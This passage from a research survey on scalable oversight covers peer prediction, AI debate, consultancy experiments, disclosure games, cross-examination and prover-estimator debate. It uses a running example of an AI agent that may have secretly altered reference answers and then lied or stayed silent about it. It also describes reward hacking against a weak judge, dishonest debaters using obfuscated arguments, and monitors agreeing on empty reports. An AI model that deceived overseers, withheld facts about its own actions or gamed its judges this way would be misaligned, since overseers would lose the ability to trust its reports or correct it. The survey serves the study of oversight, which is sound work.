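| What both monitors do | Pay 1 for a match | Match minus chance agreement | Qiu and colleagues' score |
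|---|---|---|---|
| Read the log honestly | 0.905 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| Always report "clean" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Report a trace on odd-numbered runs | 1 | 0.5 | 0.693 |

The second and third rules make honesty better than a constant answer but far worse than the odd-number rule. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes that participants have no private signal except their personal answers. Gao and colleagues prove that for any payment rule that uses only the participants' reports and works without knowing how the observations are distributed, there are settings in which honesty is not the best equilibrium for everyone. If honest work takes effort, there are settings in which everyone would prefer another equilibrium.

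Participants could also swap the labels, reporting "altered" for "not altered" and vice versa. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that, for a large class of rules designed without knowledge of the prior, honesty can never pay more than such a swap. Schoenebeck and Yu consider the swap unnatural, and note that participants who swap labels still have to do all the work. An overseer who knows the truth in a few cases could spot the swap and reverse it.

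The evidence is mixed on whether people settle on empty answers in practice. Gao and colleagues cite several experiments in which participants were truthful and one in which they coordinated on uninformative reports. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) points out that nobody told the participants in such an experiment that honesty was an equilibrium, though a real surveyor would want to. Some later rules do not depend on what participants expect of one another. Those in *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) make honesty at least as good as any other strategy whatever the others do, and strictly better than an uninformative one if the others are honest. These rules need a batch of similar tasks, and each participant must treat every task the same way. Monitors that can recognise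 particular runs may not do so.

Gao and colleagues prefer spot checks. With some probability, the overseer obtains a trusted report and pays the participant for agreeing with it. Otherwise, the overseer pays a fixed sum. If careful work costs the participant 1 and earns on average 10 more than the best lazy answer when a check occurs, checking a tenth of the reports is enough to make the work worthwhile, whatever the other participants do. Gao and colleagues also proved that, for every applicable peer prediction rule they knew of, combining the rule with spot checks requires at least as many checks as this simple scheme to make honesty the best equilibrium for everyone, because the checks must also overcome the incentive to agree on an uninformative answer.

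A trusted reader of the late log would make the monitors read more carefully, but would not change which answers earn the agent a reward. Checking the agent requires evidence it does not control. The overseer could keep a copy of the original answers for a random tenth of runs, without the agent being able to tell which ones. The agent would then lose on average by lying if the penalty for a detected lie were more than ten times the gain.

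## Debate when both debaters can see the evidence

Peer prediction offers the agent nothing for revealing a fact that only it knows. Debate takes a different approach and gives a second AI system a reason to expose the first one's lies. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed it as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. It works as follows:

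1. Both systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer, and the two answers may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most true and useful information.

The game is zero-sum, so each system wins only if the other loses. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues say has to be tested in each setting. Where the claim holds, systems that train by debating copies of themselves should learn that honesty wins.

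### How a short exchange can settle a long question

Suppose someone asks two systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to compare everything about the two places, because each debater picks the objection it thinks the other cannot answer.

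Suppose Alice claims that there are 170 primes below 1,000. The correct number is 168, but the judge has no time to count. Alice must also say how many of the primes are below 500. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half of the range must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about ten rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The method requires Bob to know which half is wrong, and in this example he can find out by counting the primes himself.

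In the experiment, the judge lacked information rather than computing time. Two AI players saw a handwritten digit that the judge, a small image classifier, could not see. One player argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the players chose the six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar did not have to commit to one wrong digit at the start.

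Irving and colleagues also describe an informal game for people, in which two players argue about whether a photograph hidden from the judge shows a cat or a dog. Each may reveal only one pixel but can make any number of claims about the picture. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he leaves it covered, he concedes that she is right. His choice not to reveal it counts as evidence only because he can see the photograph. They note that debate is useless for deciding how a coin landed if nobody reveals the coin.

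### Consultancy as the comparison

Researchers measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer before the judge. They usually assign the answer at random, so the consultant argues for the wrong one half the time. The judge can ask questions but hears no opposing case.

In the answer-file example, suppose the overseer has no time to read the late log, but the debaters have read it and can quote lines that the overseer can verify. In a debate, the system arguing "altered" quotes a trace whenever there is one, so the overseer can infer that the log is clean if that system quotes nothing. The overseer therefore does as well as the best possible reader, catching 20 of the 100 alterations in 1,000 runs and making 18 false accusations. But a consultant assigned to argue "not altered" would not mention a trace. If the consultant's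 side were assigned at random, the overseer would catch only about 10 alterations and make 9 false accusations.

Debate thus saves the overseer the work of reading the log, but the 90.2% ceiling remains.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

In early experiments with human debaters, judges could skim a story for 90 seconds before reading one or two rounds of argument about it. The arguments did not significantly improve their answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, made the judges depend more on the debaters. They used hard comprehension questions about science fiction stories from the QuALITY dataset. Both debaters could read the whole story, but the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters belonged to New York University's debating team.

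Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, even though they saw less of the story in debates (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8% in consultancies). Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need fewer quotations to support it. In 52% of the wrong verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In 46% of the wrong verdicts after debates, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence.

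Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 used few new quotations and was bad at defending wrong answers, so judges often caught it when it was a dishonest consultant.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used the same dataset and again let both debaters read the story. The debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, and for each turn another model chose the most persuasive of 16 drafts. The judges were either people or another copy of GPT-4-Turbo.

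| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 48% | 60% |
| A consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |

An AI judge that read the story itself was right 92.5% of the time. Verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the added skill helped the side with the right answer more, but they were less accurate when consultants were more persuasive.

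These gains depended on the quotations. Judges were less accurate when the debaters could only argue, and more accurate when they could only quote. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater on the wrong side could invent another version of the story, and the judge could not find out.

They also asked the AI judge for several verdicts on each transcript and took the majority verdict. This raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points for debates but lowered it slightly for consultancies. Repeated votes can correct occasional misreadings of a transcript but cannot supply a quotation that a consultant has left out. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) also lets both debaters read the text while the judge sees only the debate.

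### When the judge can see the task too

A judge may also be weaker than the debaters even with the same information. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters or consultant could read. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and images, the judge had the same material as everyone else. The debaters were copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

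Debate produced more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task, but it did not always beat a judge answering alone. On the article tasks, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but no judge did as well with debate as when it read the article. On the text tasks without an article, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no clear difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, while Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 were more accurate alone.

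Consultancy is also easy to beat if half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. When Kenton and colleagues counted only the cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, that answer was right for 88% of the article questions. Judges who trusted the consultant were therefore usually right, and they did better on these questions than with a debate. But they were just as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong. In debates, judges accepted far fewer wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

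By 2026, researchers had a clearer idea of when an opponent helps a judge who can see everything. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle and defended its solution. A second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. A weaker judge, which could see the problem and solution, then decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic.

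Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. For three of the five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points, although a simpler prompt halved the gain for one of them. The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. For the other two pairs, the critic made no measurable difference.

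| Debaters | Judge | Gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that gained, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the critic's objections. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82% of the correct verdicts examined after consultancies, but in only 31% after debates. There were only five pairs, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show which condition matters more.

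Almost all the benefit of debate came from the critic's first message, and removing the later rebuttals barely changed the scores. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant still left scores below those from debate. An overseer who wants a verdict on a single piece of work may therefore need only one independent critique, if the critic can see what is wrong.

In these tasks the critic was more skilled than the judge but had no additional evidence. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) notes the same limit for AI agents that discuss shared documents.

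### Training with a critic

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train systems, and a rebuttal that leaves a verdict unchanged may still affect what a system learns. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They rewarded a model related to Gemini 2.5 Flash when a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answers to mathematics problems. Without a critic, the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted, a failure called reward hacking, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell.

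In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions and earned a reward when the judge rejected them. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. The longer period of reliability matters more than the modest gain in peak accuracy, because in real use there would be no correct answers to show when to stop training.

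The critic could mislead the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The final experiments limited its messages to between 50 and 150 words, which also kept it from fully explaining complicated errors. The critic saw the problem and the written solution but not the solver's private reasoning, and the same model played both roles.

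### Judges with mistaken beliefs

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked whether debate can change a judge's mind. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the judges began with a true general belief about the topic and half with a false one. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, had no source text and argued from what they had learned in training.

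Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while the accuracy of those who heard a consultant instead fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its rise could have come from unsure people guessing again. The final difference between the groups, about nine percentage points, is also small for an experiment with fewer than a hundred or so people in each group. The results are encouraging, but they favor debate over consultancy less strongly than the two changes in accuracy suggest.

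Combining several human judges' votes after the debate raised accuracy further. The accuracy of a majority vote rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and that of a vote weighted by confidence rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy.

Debate helped some AI judges but not others. In one test, the judges received no instructions about what to believe. Most of the larger models already knew the answers, so they had little room to improve. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. In the next test, Carro and colleagues instructed the judges to hold a true or false belief. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Claude Sonnet 4. None of the three small open models improved significantly in any version of the test.

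Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem. Carro and colleagues built panels of three and seven judges in which those with true beliefs either outnumbered those with false beliefs by one or were outnumbered by one. With copies of Claude Sonnet 4 as judges, the accuracy of a three-judge majority vote rose from 50.5% before the debate to 53.8% after it, which could be chance. Seven judges did not do significantly better than three. Making three judges reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%.

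The minority judges' behavior shows why discussion did so little. In panels of three copies, 25% of judges who were in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, 54% of minority judges gave way. Those who had started with the true belief abandoned the right answer more often than those with the false belief adopted it (26% versus 18% in panels of three, and 17% versus 9% in panels of seven), even though they were slightly more confident. This difference in switching was not statistically significant after controlling for confidence. The judges with false beliefs may also have followed their instructions more rigidly.

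The pattern reversed in panels of different models. In panels of seven, 28% of judges in the minority with a false belief switched to the right answer, while only 11% of those with a true belief switched away from it. Discussion raised these panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, which was 3 points above their accuracy before the debate (61.3%). The models also had different invented personalities, so the experiment cannot show whether the mix of models or the mix of personalities helped.

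Like Shu's judges, the minority judges in these panels had no evidence beyond what the other judges had, so we can probably infer little from these rates about a monitor with a copy of the answer file.

### The case no one has tested

The experiments differ widely in what the judge could see, but much less in how they divided the evidence between the debaters.

| Experiment | What both debaters had | What the judge had |
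|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues | The whole image | A few pixels |
| Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues | The whole story | Arguments and quotations |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), article tasks | The whole article | Arguments and quotations |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024), other tasks | The question and any image | The same, plus the arguments |
| Elasky and colleagues | The problem and the solution | The same, plus the arguments |
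| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | The problem and the solution | The same, plus the criticism |
| Carro and colleagues | The statements and the same model's knowledge | The statements and the arguments |

In every row, a debater who lied faced an opponent with the same evidence. The high accuracies in the story experiments therefore show that debate can bring out a fact the judge does not know when both debaters know it, but not how well debate works when only one does.

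No published experiment with AI systems seems to have given the decisive passage to just one of two opposing debaters. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which analyses debate mathematically, mentions debaters with different, incomplete information only as a possible extension. The forecasting experiment by Li and colleagues gave agents different documents, but the agents were cooperating and had nothing to gain by hiding what they knew. In one example, three agents had to predict whether commitments to a sale would exceed $1.8 billion. Two of them had private documents containing the actual figure, $1.39 billion, and sharing their reasons helped the group correct its forecast.

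Michael and colleagues suggest that using the same model on both sides could remove differences in access to information. That works for anything the model learned in training. But in the answer-file example, a fresh copy of the agent would not know what the original did before logging began, unless someone gave it a record.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run with the QuALITY stories. Researchers could give one debater a copy without the passage that settles the question, without telling that debater what was missing. They would need to do this to the debater with the right answer in some debates and to the one with the wrong answer in others. An honest debater who alone had the passage could quote it, but a dishonest one could leave it out, and the opponent might never know to ask about it.

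## Debate when only one debater knows the fact

Suppose the agent in the answer-file example debates a second model that has read the late log. The agent argues that it left the answers alone, and the second model argues that the agent changed them. If the log contains a trace of the change, the second model can quote it, but if the agent is lying and the log is clean, the second model has nothing to quote. It can remind the judge that a clean log still leaves an 8.3% chance that the agent altered the answers, but it could say the same if the agent were honest.

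In the experiments where both debaters could read the whole story, a judge could reasonably believe a claim that a well-informed opponent failed to refute. Here only the agent knows the fact, so the opponent can't refute a false denial any better than a true one, and the judge learns nothing from its failure to do so. On this point the debate has become a consultancy, and the opponent can help the judge only with what the log contains.

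### What a second debater's knowledge is worth

*Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) presents a mathematical model of debate between AI models that know different things. Each possible answer is a vector in a space with many dimensions. Model A can produce only answers in its own part of the space, V_A, and model B only those in V_B. A unit vector w represents the overseer's standards, and an answer scores higher the further it extends in the direction of w.

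The best score that A can reach alone, K_A, is then the length of the shadow that w casts on V_A, and the same goes for K_B. Young assumes that two debaters can together reach any answer in the combined space, where the best score is K_AB. The advantage of debate is the improvement over the better model alone:

Δ = K_AB − max(K_A, K_B).

Let A be the model with the higher score, and let η be the length of the part of w that lies in the directions B adds. These directions are at right angles to everything A has, so Pythagoras's theorem gives K_AB² = K_A² + η², and therefore

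Δ = √(K_A² + η²) − K_A.

If A scores 0.8 alone, debate adds only 0.006 when η is 0.1, but 0.2 when η is 0.6. For small η the advantage is roughly η²/(2K_A), where K_A is A's score alone, so Young concludes that a debate between similar models is unlikely to be worthwhile.

Young distinguishes three regimes:

- Shared knowledge: η is zero and debate adds nothing.
- One-sided private knowledge: one debater knows a better answer that the other does not, and according to Young debate has a positive advantage.
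- Compositional private knowledge: the best answer combines something from each debater. The advantage is again positive, but the debaters may fail to achieve it.

The formula gives the agent and its opponent no advantage, even though they seem to belong in the one-sided regime. If B knows everything relevant that A knows and something more, B can produce the best pooled answer by itself, so K_B equals K_AB and Δ is zero.

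In Young's example of the one-sided regime, debate has a positive advantage because each debater has information the other lacks. The space has three directions, e₁, e₂ and e₃. Model A has e₁ and e₂, model B has e₁ and e₃, and w points halfway between e₂ and e₃. Each model scores 0.71 alone, and together they score 1. If w pointed along e₂ instead, A would score 1 alone and B would add nothing.

The formula measures how much better two models could do together than the better one could do alone at its best, and zero is the correct value here. The agent already knows what it did, so adding its opponent's knowledge cannot improve on what it could tell the overseer. However, the agent may withhold what it knows. Learning the fact would raise the overseer's accuracy by 9.8 points, from 90.2% to 100%, but that gain gives the agent no reason to reveal it.

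The model also assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly, so it predicts no benefit from any debate between two copies of the same AI model. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, however, such debates helped judges who could not read the story.

Young does consider debaters who withhold what they know. In one version, each debater earns the score of the joint answer plus a bonus for arguing strategically instead of contributing its knowledge. If the joint answer scores 1 when both contribute and 0.7 when neither does, they cooperate only while the bonus is below 0.3. In another, a debater reveals at least a fraction γ of the most useful information it has left in every round. Everything relevant comes out eventually, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/γ, but nothing comes out if γ is zero. Both versions take the temptation to withhold as given. Young argues that in the one-sided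 case a debater who withholds loses to an opponent who uses its own private knowledge, so the argument applies only if the opponent has some.

### How suspicion of silence brings out proof

Economists have studied the holder's incentive in what they call disclosure or persuasion games. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) considers a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. The salesman can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can test the product. A buyer who thinks better of the product orders more, and the salesman earns a commission on the order, so the salesman has a reason to hide bad data. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the buyer still learns everything relevant, because the buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing.

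The same reasoning applies to an agent with an unforgeable record of its own actions. Suppose it altered between zero and four of the reference answers, with all five numbers equally likely, and wants the overseer to believe the number is low. If the overseer took silence to mean the average, two, then agents that altered none or one would do better to show their records. Those still silent would have altered two, three or four answers, an average of three, so an agent that altered two would show its record as well. The average among the rest would then be 3.5, so an agent that altered three would too. Only an agent that altered all four has nothing to gain from showing its record, so the overseer can infer from silence that the agent altered all four. Economists call this process unravelling.

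Milgrom's proof is more general and very short. The salesman can always show everything, so any other report he chooses must leave the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as the full data would. A rational buyer's opinions are also right on average, so if they are never too low, they can never be too high. The buyer's opinion is therefore always the one the full data would produce.

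This argument needs only one interested party and no opponent, provided the judge draws the right conclusion from silence. A judge with little time can use a weaker version of the same rule. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman presents the most favourable ones and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those presented.

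The result depends on the buyer being able to detect that the salesman is hiding something. Milgrom acknowledges that this is an extreme assumption. In effect, the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

### When an innocent party may have no proof

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examines why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not change the company's future earnings. One explanation is that some managers have no forecast and cannot prove it. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that when some sellers likewise have no news and cannot prove it, a buyer should not assume the worst about a silent seller, and sellers with bad news can hide among those with none.

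The answer-file example, with its 10% prior chance of an alteration, shows how much protection this gives. Suppose an innocent agent can prove its innocence 80% of the time, for instance because a backup happened to run at the right moment, and a guilty agent never can. In 1,000 runs, 720 of the 900 innocent agents show their proof. The other 180 say nothing, and neither do the 100 guilty ones, so

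P(altered | silence) = 100 / 280 ≈ 36%.

Silence more than triples the suspicion, yet most silent agents are innocent. How much silence reveals depends on how often innocent agents have proof:

| Innocent agents with proof | Chance that a silent agent is guilty |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 80% | 36% |
| 95% | 69% |
| 99% | 92% |
| All | 100% |

An overseer who believed that all innocent agents had proof, when only 80% did, would convict 180 innocent agents while catching 100 guilty ones. *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games* (Rappoport, 2025) establishes the general pattern behind the table, which is that the more evidence a receiver expects the sender to have, the less favourably the receiver responds to any incomplete disclosure.

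Even imperfect proof makes the late log more useful. Suppose that whether an innocent agent has proof is unrelated to whether the log has a false trace. Among the 962 runs with a clean log, about 256 agents stay silent, and 80 of those (31%) are guilty. An overseer could therefore investigate only these 256 cases instead of all 962 and still find all 80 guilty agents. Without any investigation, convicting only silent agents with a trace in the log is right 91.6% of the time. This is only slightly better than the 90.2% from convicting on a trace alone, but false accusations fall from 18 to about 4.

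### Who bears the burden of proof

A judge has to decide a dispute even when neither side proves anything. *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* (Shin, 1994) describes an arbitrator who must set the compensation a defendant owes a plaintiff, using only what the two of them can prove. Because the arbitrator cannot verify how much either of them knows, Shin writes, the unravelling argument "has no force". In some equilibria, however, the arbitrator can follow a simple rule.

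By Bayes' rule, if neither debater offers proof, that should count against the one who was more likely to have proof if it was telling the truth. Suppose that guilt and innocence are equally likely at first, that an innocent agent could prove its case 80% of the time, and that an opponent could prove a guilty agent's alteration 20% of the time. Neither side would then have proof in 20% of cases where the agent is innocent and 80% of cases where it is guilty, so the odds after mutual silence are 4 to 1 against the agent. If the opponent had better access to evidence, the odds would favour the agent.

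*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares two opposed parties with an arbitrator who investigates alone. The opposed parties produce strictly better decisions, even if the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because the arbitrator can assign the burden of proof between them. An overseer could gain something similar from debate, but would need to know roughly how often each debater would have evidence. That may be hard to estimate for an agent whose early actions left no record.

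Suspicion can also harm an honest party that knows the truth but cannot prove it. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a game in which one AI agent knew which room was deadly and the others did not. In 79 runs the informed agent behaved honestly, yet about half of the 237 uninformed agents expressed doubt about its warnings. The rate was 84% for Claude Opus 5 and 76% for Claude Fable 5. Of the uninformed agents that expressed doubt, 44% entered the deadly room, compared with 21% of those that did not. These are correlations, and the agents were players, not judges, but the experiment illustrates the problem an honest debater faces when it alone knows a fact and cannot prove it.

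### When competition between informed parties helps

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examine the common belief that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. One party may be enough if the judge reasons well about the parties' motives and already knows a good deal about the subject, but even several may not be enough for a less capable judge. If the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, however, competition can reduce how much the judge has to know or suspect.

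*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the condition under which Milgrom and Roberts obtain full disclosure. Whatever the truth is, some party must want the judge to know it, and the parties must be able to prove what they know. This usually holds in a debate where both sides have read the same story, because any passage that damages one debater helps the other.

In the answer-file example, the condition holds only when the agent is innocent and has proof, because it then has an incentive to show the overseer that proof. When the agent is guilty, only the opponent has an incentive to reveal the fact, but it does not have it. Giving the opponent a stronger incentive to win would not give it the fact.

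Competition can even reduce disclosure. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies, each of which decides whether to publish full information about how well its drug works for each patient. For any patient, each drug has a 20% chance of working well. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, while the other half buy only a drug that is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company publishes, each sells to 25% of patients. If both publish, each sells to 34%. But a company that publishes alone sells to only 20%, because many patients discover that its drug will not work well for them and buy the other one. Each company therefore sells more by not publishing, whatever the other does.

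If each company could also publish information about its rival's drug, both would want to do so, and all the information could come out. The companies' motives would be the same as before, but each could now reveal facts that the other would prefer to hide.

### Cross-examination

A judge who cannot check a fact may still catch its holder in a contradiction. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on experiments in which people debated physics questions under rules meant for AI systems. Dishonest debaters often made a vague statement early on and later gave it whichever meaning was most convenient. For AI debaters, the researchers propose saving a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which does not know where the debate has gone since, and quote its answers to the judge.

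This resembles questioning suspects in separate rooms. A dishonest debater must either settle every detail of its story in advance, which lets the opponent know what to attack, or risk giving conflicting answers.

Cross-examination can sometimes expose an agent that lies about a fact only it knows. The opponent could save several copies of the agent and ask each one what it did in the minutes before logging began. An agent that has invented an elaborate account may contradict itself. But a plain denial contains few details to contradict, and every copy has the same knowledge and the same reason to protect the story. Consistent answers therefore don't show that the story is true. An honest agent that remembers its work poorly could also seem less credible than a careful liar.

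In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle much harder problems. The original proposal covered the class PSPACE, and according to Barnes and Christiano, cross-examination extends this to NEXP. NEXP includes questions whose supporting arguments are far too long for anyone to read in full, as long as a person could check each step. Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano came to think that, with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only conclusions that a debater has the computing resources to verify.

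### A flaw that neither side can find

This pessimism comes from the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can present a long argument for a false conclusion, with errors in only a few steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

The simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has been able to find. Fast tests show that the number is not prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factors, and supports this by claiming that it has none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these supporting claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without learning where the factors lie. If the debaters keep dividing the range into smaller pieces, they will almost always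 end on a piece that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater's claim about that piece will be correct.

An honest argument can look much the same to the judge as an obfuscated one. In both cases one debater defends a long chain of steps, the other insists there is an error somewhere, and any step the judge checks is probably sound. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, checking ten at random finds the error 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool a judge in practice, because people can understand that finding factors is hard. But they constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, and saw no easy way to tell these arguments from honest ones. The honest arguments were long too. Two they had worked out less than halfway already had around 30 steps each, and the judge often needed to be at least 99%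 confident about a single step to side with the honest debater.

The opponent of a lying agent also cannot point to the error, but for a different reason:

| | Private fact | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| Who can locate the falsehood | The liar | Neither debater |
| Does the opponent know the conclusion is false? | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Would honesty from the liar settle the matter? | Yes, if the judge believed it | It would settle the conclusion but not locate the flaw |
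| What else would settle it | A record of what happened | More computing time or a simpler argument |

The factors of RSA-2048 are determined by a public number, so a faster computer or a better method could eventually find them. But if an action left no trace in anything the opponent can read, the opponent can't recover it with any amount of computing.

### Asking for probabilities instead of errors

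Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond to the obfuscated arguments problem by changing what the opponent has to do. One way to avoid the problem is to make debaters write out the whole argument, but that gives up much of what debate was meant to save. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, an AI's own reasoning may be short while the version a person could check is too long to produce. The new procedure keeps the method of exploring only a small part of the argument. It runs as follows:

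1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives his probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and lists a few subclaims that together would settle the question.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice named, she gains and he loses. If they imply an error in the other direction, she loses and he gains.
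4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it with higher stakes.
5. In the last round, a person judges a claim small enough to check, and this judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

In the original version, Bob had to find the false step. Now he only has to give reasonable estimates of how likely each step is to be false, and Alice has to show that his estimates are unreasonable.

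Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of a large number into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains the smaller factor. Bob knows that one of them must, but neither he nor Alice knows which, so he gives each range a 10% chance. The range Alice picks probably doesn't contain the factor, in which case Bob's estimate is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, his next estimates are about 1% each. She earns very little from such small errors, and she has already lost her chance of an initial reward because Bob gave almost no probability to her false answer.

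Suppose Alice's argument is correct, she knows the answer to every subclaim, and Bob dishonestly calls them all doubtful. Eventually he must either give an accurate probability or face the human judge. The stakes rise each round, so Alice then gains more than she lost earlier.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can earn at least a fixed average reward, whatever Bob does, if her argument meets a condition called stability. They also prove that a dishonest Alice cannot reliably earn that much against a Bob with somewhat more computing power than she has, whether or not her argument is stable. Alice's average reward therefore shows whether training has worked. The proof requires each step to have only a few subclaims, because each additional subclaim multiplies Bob's work by more than eight.

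Stability means that the conclusion does not depend too delicately on the subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the argument concludes that most studies do. Overturning this majority would take errors in a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones. If the errors fall on favourable studies at random, each has a 25% chance of being wrong when the conclusion fails, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. By contrast, an argument with 100 subclaims that must all be true has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each can add up to certain failure. The procedure takes less work than writing out the full argument only when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims.

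An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. The corrected version, dated July 2026, uses the separate probability of each subclaim, as in the formula above.

The condition excludes some correct arguments. If every argument that an honest Alice can find is unstable, Bob can defeat her by giving low probabilities to many subclaims, and the judge rejects a true answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the procedure cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. They also think it sensible to distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many uncertain judgements. It is unclear how often honest debaters would lose this way. The long honest arguments in the physics debates seem to be vulnerable, since an error in any of their many steps could ruin the whole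 argument.

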